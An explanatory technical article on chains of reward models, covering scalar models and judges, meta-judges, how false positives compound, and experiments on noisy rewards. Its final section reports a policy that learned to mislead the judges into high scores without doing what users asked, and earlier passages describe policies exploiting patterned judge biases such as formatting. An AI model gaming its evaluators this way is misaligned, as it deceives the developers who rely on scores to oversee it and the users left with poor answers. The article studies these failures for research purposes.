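# Compounding errors and false positives when one reward model supervises another

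## What it means for one reward model to supervise another

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a language model's outputs. Developers use the scores late in building a chatbot or reasoning system, once the language model can already predict text and follow instructions. Further training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. The language model being trained is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions. Developers also use reward models to pick the best of several answers when the language model is in use, and to remove poor examples before training, as *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes.

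In the original form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compared responses and the reward model learned to imitate their choices. Today a second reward model often does part of that work, either by choosing between responses or by checking the first model's output. The first model can then learn the second model's mistakes, and the policy trained on the first model's scores has no way to separate those mistakes from correct judgments.

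### Scalar reward models and judges

The older design is the scalar reward model, which reads a prompt and a response and returns one number, with no explanation. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, describe the usual construction: take a language model and add a layer that turns its final internal state into a score. The training data are preference pairs, that is, two responses to the same prompt with a label for the one that a person preferred. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x, y₊ for the preferred response and y₋ for the other. Training then minimises, on average over the pairs,

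loss = −log σ( r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋) )

where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a probability. The σ term is the model's estimate of how likely a person is to prefer y₊. With scores of 3 for the preferred response and 1 for the other, the estimate is 0.88 and the loss 0.13; with the scores the other way round, the loss is 2.13.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, and the label doesn't record why the winner won. If winners in the data tend to be longer or more neatly laid out, the reward model can easily lower its loss by favoring length and layout. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) names both as features that scalar reward models tend to overweight.

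A judge, also called a generative reward model, is a language model that writes out its evaluation. It reads the prompt and one or more responses, writes a critique giving its reasons, and ends with a verdict, which is either a choice between two responses or a score for one. Developers hope that writing out its reasons makes a judge rely less on surface features. There is some evidence for this. Mahan and colleagues found that a judge trained on preference data matched scalar reward models on familiar kinds of prompt and did clearly better on unfamiliar ones. A scalar reward model also returns the same number each time for the same response, whereas a judge's evaluation varies between runs, so a developer can collect many judgements and take a majority vote.

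Reinforcement learning uses these scores to update the policy. In GRPO, a common group-relative method, the trainer samples several responses to one prompt and scores them. Each response's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

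A judge is itself a language model, so the same method can train it. The sampled outputs are now judgements, and something has to score them. The simplest way is to compare the verdict with a label and ignore the reasons, which is called verdict-only training.

### Why developers build chains of reward models

Some tasks don't need a reward model, because a program can score the output by running unit tests on code or comparing a sum with the known answer. Such checks require a known answer or a precise specification, and a letter of condolence or career advice has neither. For these tasks, the score has to come from a person or from a model that stands in for one.

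Human feedback is slow and expensive to collect, and written critiques cost more than labels. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* that most preference datasets record only which response won, because good human critiques are hard to obtain at scale. A developer who wants to train a judge to reason well therefore has far fewer human critiques than labels, and uses a model to make up for the missing critiques.

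Production systems have moved in the same direction. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of language models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, says the company dropped scalar reward models for tasks that are hard to verify because those models require extensive human annotation. DeepSeek instead uses training data built around rubrics (lists of explicit criteria) and has the policy network itself act as the judge. Reinforcement learning trains the network in both roles with only a small set of human annotations. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) also finds rubric-like criteria in the reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3, though it warns that developers document these practices only in part. According to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), rubric rewards extend reinforcement learning beyond checkable tasks but make it depend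 heavily on the quality of the model that applies the rubric.

### Labelling, grading and filtering

One reward model can supervise another by labelling its training data. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, score responses from 0 to 9. They used the resulting set of about 164,000 examples to train smaller judges, with between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, which then scored the responses of policies in training. In this experiment gpt-oss-120b is a gold judge, a strong model whose verdicts the experimenters treat as the truth when measuring weaker judges. Outside an experiment, no such truth is available. If the labelling model has a blind spot, its labels have it too, and a smaller judge that reproduces them perfectly will look perfect when tested against more labels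 from the same source.

In grading, a meta reward model scores the judge's judgements during training, and the score becomes part of the judge's reward. Such a model is also called a MetaRM, meta-judge or meta-verifier, and it may be scalar or generative. Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026), in *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*, distinguish a judge from a meta-judge by their inputs. A judge receives a prompt and the answers to it, while a meta-judge also receives the judge's evaluation and assesses it. Meta reward models differ in what they compare the judge's reasons with. The one in R-Align compares them with a set of reference reasons and returns yes or no. *EnGRICH* (2026) draws general criteria from human critiques and applies them to pairs that have only a preference label.

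Grading errors are harder to find in advance than labelling errors. Labels exist before training begins, so anyone can inspect a sample of them. A grader has to score whatever the judge writes at step 500, after training has pushed the judge towards the kinds of reasons the grader rates highly, whether or not those ratings are correct.

Filtering comes later still, when the judge is already in use. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) sampled up to 32 judgements of the same responses from their judge, DeepSeek-GRM. They scored each judgement with a scalar meta reward model and took a vote over only the top-scoring half. Filtering doesn't change the judge's weights, so a filtering mistake affects only one result, unless that result is used as a reward to train a policy, which then learns from it.

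One system can combine these forms of supervision. In R-Align, Google's Gemini-3-Pro writes the reference reasons (labelling), and a meta reward model compares the judge's reasons with them (grading).

### One chain, from people to the policy

The system of Wang and colleagues has all four stages: people, a meta reward model, a judge and a policy. It uses two forms of outside labels, which come from people or a mechanical check rather than from a model in the chain. All of its roughly 164,000 training pairs have a preference label, and the part of the data from a collection called HelpSteer3 also has critiques in which human annotators explain what is right or wrong with the responses.

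On the HelpSteer3 pairs, a commercial language model, gpt-5-mini, extracts the main arguments from the human critique and the judge's critique and measures how much they overlap. The judge's reasons count as sound if the overlap score is above one half. The meta reward model, a scalar model, learns to predict the resulting reward from the prompt, the two responses and the judge's critique. It doesn't see the human critique, so it can also grade judgements on all the other pairs, which have none.

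The judge then trains on both parts of the data. Its reward is 0 for a wrong verdict and, for a right one, 1 plus a bonus for its reasons. The bonus comes from comparing those reasons with the human critique where there is one, and from the meta reward model everywhere else. The trained judge then supplies the rewards for a policy. It can only compare responses two at a time, so Wang and colleagues scored the policy's responses by running them through a double-elimination tournament.

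The human critiques therefore reach the meta reward model and, on HelpSteer3 only, the judge. The preference labels reach the judge on every pair. Neither reaches the policy directly. While the policy trains, no person or mechanical check evaluates whether a response was good, and everything the policy learns about human preferences comes through the judge.

Systems differ a good deal in where they stop using outside labels. In the experiment with gpt-oss-120b, no outside labels enter the chain. The gold judge labels the data for the smaller judges and also evaluates the finished policies.

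### Two kinds of false positive

Suppose a user asks whether water boils at a lower temperature on a high mountain. Response A uses three bullet points to explain that it does, because the air pressure is lower, and that pasta takes longer to cook there as a result. Response B is a single paragraph claiming that water boils at a higher temperature there. The label favours A. The judge also picks A, and its stated reason is that the bullet points make the answer easy to scan.

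The verdict is right, but the reasons leave out the factual error in B, the one thing that matters. A judgement that earns reward in this way is a false-positive judgement, and Lai and colleagues call the phenomenon spurious correctness. The mountain example is invented, but similar ones have been published. In an example from Lai and colleagues, a judge compares replies to someone whose presentation went badly and picks the kind one, but gives its bulleted list as the reason. In one from Wang and colleagues, a judge calls two accounts of the French Revolution factually correct and picks the better one for its structure, although the human annotator had found historical inaccuracies in the other.

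Verdict-only training pays such a judgement in full. The reward is

R = 1 if the verdict matches the label, and 0 otherwise

and the reasons appear nowhere in it. Say the trainer samples eight judgements of the mountain pair. Three pick A and cite the factual error, three pick A and cite the bullet points, and two pick B. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43, so all six correct verdicts get an advantage of +0.58. GRPO applies that advantage to every word of the output, so training makes the sentence about bullet points more probable by the same rule as the sentence about boiling points.

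R-Align changes the rule so that R = 1 only if the verdict is right and the meta reward model also approves the reasons. If the meta reward model assesses all eight judgements correctly, the three that cite the error have an advantage of +1.29, and the three that cite bullet points drop to −0.77, the same as the two that picked the wrong response. But a meta reward model that is itself biased towards tidy formatting would approve the bullet-point reasons, and those three judgements would regain their earlier advantage.

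A meta reward model can also be flawed from the start if its training labels record only whether each verdict was correct. The one that filters judgements for DeepSeek-GRM was trained on such labels. They would mark the bullet-point judgement as good, so training on it would not teach the model to filter out similar judgements.

The bad reasons do no damage on the mountain pair, since the better response wins, but they do on the next pair if the wrong answer about boiling points is in bullet points and the right one is in a paragraph. A judge that has learned to reward bullet points picks the wrong answer, and if it is training a policy, the policy learns to give that answer. A bad response that a reward model approves is called a false-positive response. The rates at which a reward model approves bad responses and rejects good ones determine its Youden's index, a measure of how much information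 its verdicts carry.

Training a judge only on its verdicts can still shape the reasons behind them. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge that marks each step of a solution as valid or invalid and then decides whether the whole solution is correct. Only the final decision earns reward. The argument is that where a correct decision depends on following the steps, judgements that follow them faithfully will earn reward more often, so training will favour those judgements without checking any step.

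So it matters whether a judge can reach the right verdict without sound reasoning. Wang and colleagues argue that comparisons between two responses make this far too easy. A mathematical problem usually has so many possible answers that bad reasoning rarely produces the right one, but a comparison has only two possible verdicts, so a random guess earns full reward half the time. They found that right answers with invalid reasoning were rare in mathematics but common in comparisons, even for strong commercial models. Training on verdicts alone can also make a judge's reasoning worse. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, trained a judge that compares two responses criterion by criterion before choosing between them. Verdict-only reinforcement learning made its final choices more accurate but its comparisons on individual criteria less accurate.

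## How errors change as they pass from one stage to the next

Simple probability gives the combined error rate of two judges, both when one learns from the other's labels and when the two have to agree. The rates in these two cases are very different.

### A judge trained on another judge's labels

The teacher is the judge that writes the labels, and the student is the judge that learns from them. The teacher approves a fraction a₁ of bad responses (its false-positive rate) and rejects a fraction b₁ of good ones (its false-negative rate), so its Youden's index is J₁ = 1 − a₁ − b₁. The student approves a fraction a₂ of the responses the teacher rejects and rejects a fraction b₂ of those the teacher approves, so its index measured against the teacher's labels is J₂ = 1 − a₂ − b₂. We assume that the student's mistakes in copying the teacher depend only on the teacher's label, not on whether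 the response is good.

A bad response can then win the student's approval in two ways. Either the teacher rejects it and the student miscopies the label, or the teacher wrongly approves it and the student copies the label faithfully. Adding the two probabilities, and doing the same for good responses, gives the student's true error rates:

a = (1 − a₁)·a₂ + a₁·(1 − b₂) = a₂ + a₁·J₂

b = (1 − b₁)·b₂ + b₁·(1 − a₂) = b₂ + b₁·J₂

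Putting these into J = 1 − a − b leaves

J(total) = J₁ × J₂

This product rule is derived rather than measured, and the same arithmetic describes a signal passing through two noisy channels in a row. Suppose all four rates are 10%. Each stage then has a J of 0.80, and the two together have a J of 0.64. Both of the student's true error rates are 18% rather than 20%, because the two judges sometimes err on the same response and their mistakes cancel.

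When most responses are bad, the effect on approvals is larger than those figures suggest. If 20% of 1,000 responses are good, the teacher approves 180 good ones and 80 bad ones, so 31% of its approvals are bad. The student approves 164 good ones and 144 bad ones, so 47% of its approvals are bad. A third judge trained on the student's labels, with the same rates, would have a J of 0.51, and 56% of its approvals would be bad.

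Fresh labels from the teacher won't reveal the fall to 0.64, since a test on them measures only J₂, which is still 0.80.

The product rule can be too pessimistic, because a student doesn't have to reproduce every mistake in its training data. If the teacher mislabels a random 10% of responses, the most common label for each kind of response is still correct, and a student that learns the most common label can be more accurate than its teacher. But if the teacher approves every bad response that uses bullet points, the most common label for that kind of response is wrong, and a student that learns the labels accurately will repeat the mistake.

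### Two judges that must both approve

A supervisor can also check another judge's approvals, so that a response passes only if both models approve it. Some systems do this by multiplying two scores.

If two judges each have a 10% error rate and their errors are independent (one is no more likely to be wrong when the other is), a bad response passes the gate only when both are wrong, which happens 1% of the time. A good response needs approval from both judges, so it is rejected 19% of the time. Of the same 1,000 responses, the gate approves 162 good ones and 8 bad ones, so about 5% of the approved responses are bad.

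If the judges make exactly the same mistakes, the gate changes nothing, because both accept the same bad responses. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the share of bad responses is 20%.

| Arrangement | False positives | False negatives | J | Bad share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 10% | 10% | 0.80 | 31% |
| Student trained on a teacher's labels | 18% | 18% | 0.64 | 47% |
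| Gate, independent errors | 1% | 19% | 0.80 | 5% |
| Gate, errors half shared | 5.5% | 14.5% | 0.80 | 20% |
| Gate, errors fully shared | 10% | 10% | 0.80 | 31% |

A supervisor that provides labels passes on its errors, while one that checks removes only the errors it doesn't share. How many errors two real judges share has to be measured rather than calculated. Judges that start from the same language model or learn from the same labels are likely to make some of the same mistakes, so a developer shouldn't count on the 5%.

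The table also shows a weakness of J as a summary. The gate with independent errors has the same J as a single judge, because it lowers the false positive rate by nine points and raises the false negative rate by nine points, but a much smaller share of its approvals are wrong.

### What J does to training

J determines whether reinforcement learning moves the policy in the right direction. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed how GRPO behaves when a judge's verdicts are wrong at fixed rates, a setting they call RLVεR (reinforcement learning with verifiable noisy rewards).

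Let an approved response earn 1 and a rejected one 0. A good response earns 1 − b on average and a bad one earns a, so the difference between them is J. GRPO then divides rewards by their standard deviation σ, and the gap between the average advantage of good responses and that of bad ones becomes

gap = J / σ, where σ = √(q(1 − q)) and q is the share of responses that the judge approves

When 20% of responses are good, a perfect judge gives a gap of 2.50. The single judge in the table gives 1.82, and the student gives 1.39. The gate with independent errors gives 2.13 because it approves fewer responses and σ is smaller.

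If p is the policy's probability of giving a bad answer and η is the learning rate, the gap feeds into the speed of learning:

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

Every factor on the right-hand side except J is positive, so the direction of learning depends only on the sign of J. When J is above zero, bad answers die out. When J is zero, there is no systematic change, and when J is below zero, the policy learns to give bad answers. If J is positive, noise slows training but doesn't change the outcome, which Rad and colleagues summarise as "rate, not fate". They estimate that training with a judge whose J is 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect one.

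Together with the product rule, this suggests that a chain of judges that are all better than chance should slow training down but never reverse it, because the product of positive numbers is positive.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight language model, on about 10,000 Python problems. They used unit tests to get the correct verdicts, then flipped some of them at random. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems at the first attempt. Training with correct verdicts raised that to 20.8%, and training with a J of 0.7 raised it to 18.6%. With a J of zero the result was 13.4%, almost no change, and with a J of −0.1 it fell to 0.16%.

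The reversal below zero is clear, although longer answers may have exaggerated it, because the trainer gave no reward to answers that exceeded the length limit. The experiment is weaker evidence about the eventual outcome of noisy training, because each run lasted only 1,410 steps and the noisy runs were still behind the clean one when they stopped.

### How much random noise training tolerates

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found much smaller losses from noise. They trained Qwen3 8B, a larger model from the same family, on 374 short Python problems. The reward was the fraction of three unit tests that a program passed, and they scored the model on 90 other problems with uncorrupted tests. It scored 0.487 before training and reached an average peak of 0.900 when trained with correct rewards.

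They then tried 25 combinations of false-positive and false-negative rates. The peak was 0.892 with both rates at 5%, 0.869 with both at 30% (where J is only 0.40), and 0.781 with both at 50%.

That last figure seems to contradict the analysis. J is zero when both rates are 50%, so training should have taught the model nothing, yet the score rose by almost 0.3.

A more ordinary explanation is that the model could have gained a lot just by learning to finish and present its code. Early in training, many responses hit the length limit before reaching an answer. The trainer also gave a reward of −0.25 to any response without a properly marked code block, and the noise did not affect this penalty. Plesner and colleagues say that they can't fully separate this gain from better programming. The grid also used a single random seed. In a separate experiment with four seeds at 50% noise, the average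 peak was only 0.599, and the average near the end of training was 0.355, below the untrained model. Results varied greatly between the four runs. These results are not good evidence that a judge with a J of zero can teach a model to write correct programs.

The results at moderate noise are more reliable. In the experiment with several seeds, the score late in training was 0.890 without noise, 0.884 at 20% noise and 0.870 at 30%, but only 0.806 at 40%. The 95% confidence interval at 20% still extends to a loss of 2.9 points. In a small check on graduate-level science questions, with one run per setting, there was also almost no difference between clean training and training with 30% noise.

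However, Plesner and colleagues used a mild kind of noise in these experiments, mostly corrupting all the responses to a prompt together. In the grid, without formatting penalties, this noise leaves a group's advantages intact with probability (1 − a)(1 − b), reverses them all with probability ab, and otherwise gives every response the same reward, so the group provides no training signal. When a and b are both 30%, 49% of groups are intact, 9% are reversed and 42% give no signal. The average advantage is J times the correct one, so training still moves in the right direction.

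A real judge makes mistakes on individual responses, which disrupts the ranking within a group. When the experimenters flipped verdicts response by response at a rate of 10%, the peak was 0.864, compared with 0.891 when they flipped whole groups at the same rate. The difference is modest, and they ran the response-by-response version only twice.

A more important difference is that each time a problem came up in training, the experimenters made a new random draw to decide whether to corrupt its rewards. No kind of bad program could reliably earn approval, so the policy had nothing to exploit. Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that their controlled noise doesn't model a judge's persistent blind spots.

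### Errors that follow a pattern

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that language-model judges approved 35% to 67% of wrong answers that opened with a phrase like "Let's solve this problem step by step". Rule-based checkers have the opposite problem of rejecting correct answers. In one mathematics dataset, more than 38% of the answers that such a checker rejected were correct, and they were often rejected because they expressed the right value in an unexpected form.

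Two hypothetical judges both approve 90% of good responses and 10% of bad ones. The random judge gives every bad response the same 10% chance of approval. The biased judge approves every bad response with bullet points, which make up 10% of the bad ones, and rejects all other bad responses. Before training, both judges have a J of 0.80, and a developer who measured only their error rates couldn't tell them apart.

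The two judges produce different results in training. Rad and colleagues liken GRPO to natural selection. In the simplest model of this kind, the share of each type of response grows at a rate equal to its reward minus the average reward. With the random judge, good responses rise from 20% to 100%. With the biased judge, they rise to about 59% and then decline towards zero, because bad responses with bullet points always earn a reward, while good responses earn one only 90% of the time. The exact update rule affects the height of the peak but not the eventual decline. By the end, nearly every response is a bad one with bullet points, and J has fallen from 0.80 to −0.10 even though the judge hasn't changed.

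The analysis of RLVεR allows for changing error rates, since its equation uses the judge's error rates at each moment. But the reassurance about chains fails, because a judge can be better than chance on the responses a developer tested and worse than chance on the ones the policy later learns to write.

Biased false negatives are less dangerous. If a judge always rejects correct solutions that use an unusual method but is otherwise right, training replaces that method with other good solutions, and the judge makes fewer and fewer mistakes. The policy loses some variety but still ends up giving good answers.

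Patterned false positives can multiply during training, while patterned false negatives tend to disappear along with the responses they affect. A student judge also learns patterned mistakes most easily from its teacher's labels. Training a student may therefore clean up random errors that would have done little harm anyway and preserve the errors that a policy can exploit.

Plesner and colleagues also tested real judges, replacing the unit tests with language models that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy peaked at 0.871, close to the clean result. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 early in training and finished at 0.652, while the judge's rewards kept rising, a pattern typical of overoptimisation. Both judges recognised more than 90% of correct outcomes. Random noise at 40%, which has a J of only 0.20,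 gave an average peak of 0.817.

Each judge had only one training run, and the experiment didn't identify a specific flaw that the policy exploited. The comparison still suggests that tolerance for random noise is a poor guide to tolerance for a real judge's errors.

### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows how often a judge errs, it is possible to adjust the rewards. Cai and colleagues derive two ways of doing so. Backward correction replaces the judge's reward r with

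corrected reward = (r − a) / (1 − a − b)

The denominator is J. When a is 10% and b is 20%, as in the paper's main simulation, an approval becomes 1.29 and a rejection becomes −0.14. A good response, which is approved 80% of the time, then earns 1 on average, and a bad one, which is approved 10% of the time, earns 0. The correction makes the average reward right without making individual verdicts more reliable.

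Forward correction leaves the reward unchanged and weights each response's contribution to the update. Approved responses get a weight of b (here 0.2) and rejected ones a weight of b − 1 (here −0.8). The average weight is 0 for good responses and −0.7 for bad ones, so the policy improves by moving away from bad responses. This method requires knowing only the false-negative rate.

Backward correction subtracts one constant from each reward and divides by another, and GRPO's normalisation cancels any change of that kind. To keep the correction, Cai and colleagues pass the corrected rewards to the update without normalising them again. Because their corrected runs also differ from ordinary noisy GRPO in this normalisation step, it is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from knowing the error rates.

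Both methods performed nearly as well as training on clean rewards in most of the simulations. Cai and colleagues then deliberately supplied wrong error rates. Forward correction's results hardly changed when the assumed false-negative rate was anywhere from 10% to 30%. Backward correction did well when the assumed rates were too low but got worse when they were too high, because higher rates shrink the denominator in its formula. If the assumed rates are 20% and 30% instead of 10% and 20%, the difference between the reward for an approval and for a rejection grows from 1.43 to 2.0, and every wrong verdict pushes the policy further in the wrong direction.

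In a chain, a developer is likely to underestimate the error rates. Someone who tests the student against the teacher's labels will measure both rates as 10% when both are actually 18%. Backward correction would then give good responses an average of 0.90 and bad ones 0.10, which only partly repairs the errors but does no harm.

In another simulation, the judge's errors followed a pattern, and a given answer to a given problem always got the same verdict. The judge wrongly rejected 5% of correct answers in standard formats and 45% of those in riskier ones, such as decimals, and wrongly approved 20% of incorrect answers. Uncorrected training reduced the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 20.3% to 17.6%, even though J was positive for both kinds of format. This is worse than expected under "rate, not fate". Forward correction raised the score to 31.9% and backward correction to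 31.2%.

Those recoveries are impressive, but a single pair of error rates can't show which verdicts are wrong. With the biased judge, an approval would still earn a higher reward than a rejection after adjustment, and bad responses with bullet points would still get more approvals than good ones.

The error rates also have to be estimated. In a test with real checkers, Cai and colleagues used a rule-based checker for the rewards and sent a random sample of its rejections to TinyV, a small language model used to find correct answers that the rules missed. They based their estimate of the false-negative rate on the share of rejections that TinyV overturned. Forward correction with this estimate raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score to 43.1%, compared with 41.1% for the rule-based checker alone. Giving a reward whenever TinyV overturned a rejection resulted in a score of 39.3%,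 and using a language-model judge for all the rewards resulted in 29.6%.

The estimate treats TinyV's decisions as correct, so TinyV's own false positives inflate the estimated false-negative rate. How much damage a second model's mistakes do depends on how the system uses it. When TinyV assigns rewards, each false positive rewards a particular wrong answer, but when it only helps estimate the false-negative rate, its mistakes shift a single number to which forward correction is not very sensitive.

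### When false positives do more harm

In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should worry more about false positives than false negatives. They study process reward models, which score each step of a solution separately, and begin with the simple case of using a reward model to pick one of several answers.

Suppose a policy writes N answers and a judge picks one that it approves. If the judge never rejects a good answer but approves a fraction a of bad ones, then as N grows the chance of picking a good answer approaches

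g / (g + (1 − g)·a)

where g is the share of answers that are good. With g at 20% and a at 10%, the limit is 71%, however many answers the policy writes. If the judge has false negatives but no false positives, the limit is 100%, and it just takes more answers to get there. With both kinds of error, the limit is the good share of the judge's approvals. In the earlier example, that is 69% for the single judge, 53% for the student and 95% for the gate with independent errors.

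In reinforcement learning, however, the result also depends on which kind of error the judge makes. Rad and colleagues compared two judges, each with a J of 0.3. The one that rejected 70% of good programs and approved no bad ones raised the policy's score to 16.0%. The one that approved 70% of bad programs and rejected no good ones raised it to 14.6%. The first judge raised the score more because its advantage gap was larger. With about 87% of programs bad at the start, the gap is 1.56 for the judge with false negatives and 0.68 for the judge with false positives.

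But the order reverses once the policy is mostly right. If 80% of programs are good, the same formula gives 0.70 for the judge with false negatives and 1.26 for the judge with false positives. So when errors are random, false positives slow learning more on problems the policy usually gets wrong, and false negatives slow it more on problems it usually gets right. The grid from Plesner and colleagues can't provide evidence on this, because swapping the two rates leaves the distribution of advantages essentially unchanged. The stronger reason to worry about false positives in training is that a policy can learn to produce them.

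Process reward models produce many false positives. On PRMBench, a test of whether a model can recognise faulty steps, Agrawal and colleagues found that a widely used 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, approved 69.3% of incorrect steps and rejected only 4.3% of correct ones. They trace the problem partly to the training data. In PRM800K, a large public collection of labelled steps, 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the full solutions are, because one mistake makes a whole solution incorrect. A model trained to label these steps one at a time can do well by approving most of them.

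Their remedy, PRISM, has three parts:

- The reward model trains on pairs of possible next steps that follow the same partial solution, and learns to score the correct one higher. The loss is the one that scalar reward models use for pairs of responses.
- Extra wrong steps come from later in the same solution. Such a step may be true, but it is out of place because the work leading up to it is missing. This expands about 26,000 pairs to roughly 220,000 without new human labels.
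- Training begins with pairs that the model already separates by a wide margin and moves on to closer ones.

PRISM lowered the false-positive rate on PRMBench from 69.3% to 47.1% but raised the false-negative rate from 4.3% to 12.7%. Training on pairs without the extra data lowered the false-positive rate only to 61.1%, and using the extra data with the ordinary loss lowered it only to 67.0%.

PRISM could pass on errors in two ways. It labels a later step as wrong even when the step is a legitimate shortcut, which may account for some of the new false negatives. It also drops any pair in which the model currently scores the wrong step higher, on the grounds that such pairs are too hard to learn from reliably. Those are the cases where the model is most badly mistaken, so its existing errors determine which corrections are left out of its training.

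The improved model was better at choosing among finished solutions and at guiding a policy step by step, but results were mixed when it supplied the rewards for GRPO. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained with PRISM scored 42.5% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, versus 31.2% with the original reward model. It scored 9.6% versus 3.6% on AMC competition problems, but did slightly worse on two harder benchmarks, Minerva and Olympiad.

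These results don't isolate the effect of false positives, because PRISM made the reward model more informative overall. The model's J on PRMBench rose from 0.26 to 0.40, and a higher J should speed up training whether it comes from fewer false positives or fewer false negatives. A cleaner test would compare reward models that have the same J but different mixtures of the two errors. Rad and colleagues did this with random noise, but the cleaner test would use the patterned errors that real reward models make.

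## A large judge trains a small judge, which trains a language model

A judge that learns from another judge's labels makes errors that nobody chose, whereas experimenters who flip verdicts at random know exactly which errors they have added. A policy trained on the learned judge's scores may find errors that no test revealed. Liu and colleagues' experiment is an unusually clean test of this chain because the same gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, labels the small judges' training data and scores the policies trained with those judges.

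### Gold and proxy curves

The design comes from OpenAI, where Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, wanted to know how far a policy can train against an imperfect reward model before its quality falls. Human labels would have cost too much, so a scalar reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and smaller scalar reward models, called proxies, learned from those labels. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. As a policy trained against a proxy, the proxy's score kept rising, but the score from the larger model, the gold score, rose, peaked and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting policy. The gold score R followed these curves:

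R = d(α − β·d) when the proxy picks the best of several responses

R = d(α − β·log d) in reinforcement learning

Here α describes the early improvement and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors cancel it. With α at 1 and β at 0.25, the best-of-several curve peaks at d = 2 and returns to its starting level at d = 4. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their peak came later and was higher. A penalty on KL divergence only made training stop earlier on the same curve.

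In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) worked out how the peak depends on the proxy's training data. If the proxy learns from M comparisons and the policy may move by a KL divergence of K, the gain in gold score grows roughly as √min(log M, K). This form was a good fit to their tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model. Once K exceeds log M, moving the policy further no longer reliably improves the gold score. Going from 100,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit on the gain by only about 10%.

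### How the chain works

Liu and colleagues adapted the design to judges that reason in writing before scoring. They chose gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge partly because its reasoning can be inspected and partly because it belongs to a different model family from the small judges. It scored responses that a pool of language models gave to prompts from Tulu 3, a public collection.

The small judges started from Qwen3 models. Non-reasoning judges, with 1.7, 4, 8 or 14 billion parameters, learned to output the gold score directly. Reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning along with its scores, a process called distillation. They then trained with GRPO. For a gold score s and a small judge's score ŝ, both from 0 to 9, the reward was

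R = 1 − (s − ŝ)²/81

This is verdict-only training with partial credit, so a judge whose score is off by three points still gets a reward of 0.89. The GRPO stage mostly trained the judges to finish their output properly. It cut the share of malformed judgements from 5–10% to less than 1%, which suggests that the reasoning judges learned to assess quality mostly by imitation.

Each small judge then supplied the rewards for policies that started from Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-4B or Meta's open-weight Llama-3.1-8B. The policies trained for up to 1,200 steps on about 117,000 prompts that the judges had not seen in training. At intervals, the small judge and the gold judge scored the policy's answers to 1,000 other prompts. If the two scores diverge, the policy is exploiting an error that the small judge makes and the gold judge doesn't.

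### Non-reasoning and reasoning judges train different policies

Most policies trained by non-reasoning judges reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge. Their gold scores improved at first and then fell badly, as in the curves from 2022. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the fall, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent it. A KL penalty didn't prevent it either, at any of the four strengths Liu and colleagues tried.

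Policies trained by the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges also scored close to 9 with their own judge, but their gold scores kept rising too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. For policies trained by the smallest reasoning judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, gold scores fell late in training, though less than for policies trained by a non-reasoning judge of the same size.

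A test on fixed responses would not have predicted this split. Liu and colleagues measured each small judge's agreement with the gold judge on 738 test examples, using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and is given here out of 100. The 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge scored 87.8 and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9, so a developer choosing by agreement would have picked the non-reasoning judge, whose policies collapsed.

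The Llama policy trained by the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge also did very well on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compares each answer with a baseline model's. On creative writing, the policy scored 89.6% against Gemini 2.0 Flash, just above DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). These systems are far larger or more capable than an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and nothing in the training gave the policy new knowledge of how to write.

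### What the policy had learned

Liu and colleagues read about 100 of this policy's outputs and found the same strategy throughout, which was to mislead the judge into giving a high score without doing what the user had asked. The gold judge already had instructions to look for and mark down outputs written to win a high score. The experimenters rewrote these instructions several times to target this strategy, but the gold judge still approved the outputs. GPT-4.1 also approved them on Arena-Hard, even though it was comparing two answers instead of scoring one and had different prompts.

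So the high gold score late in training did not mean the outputs were good. The small judge, the gold judge and the benchmark's judge all gave high scores, and people discovered the problem only by reading the outputs.

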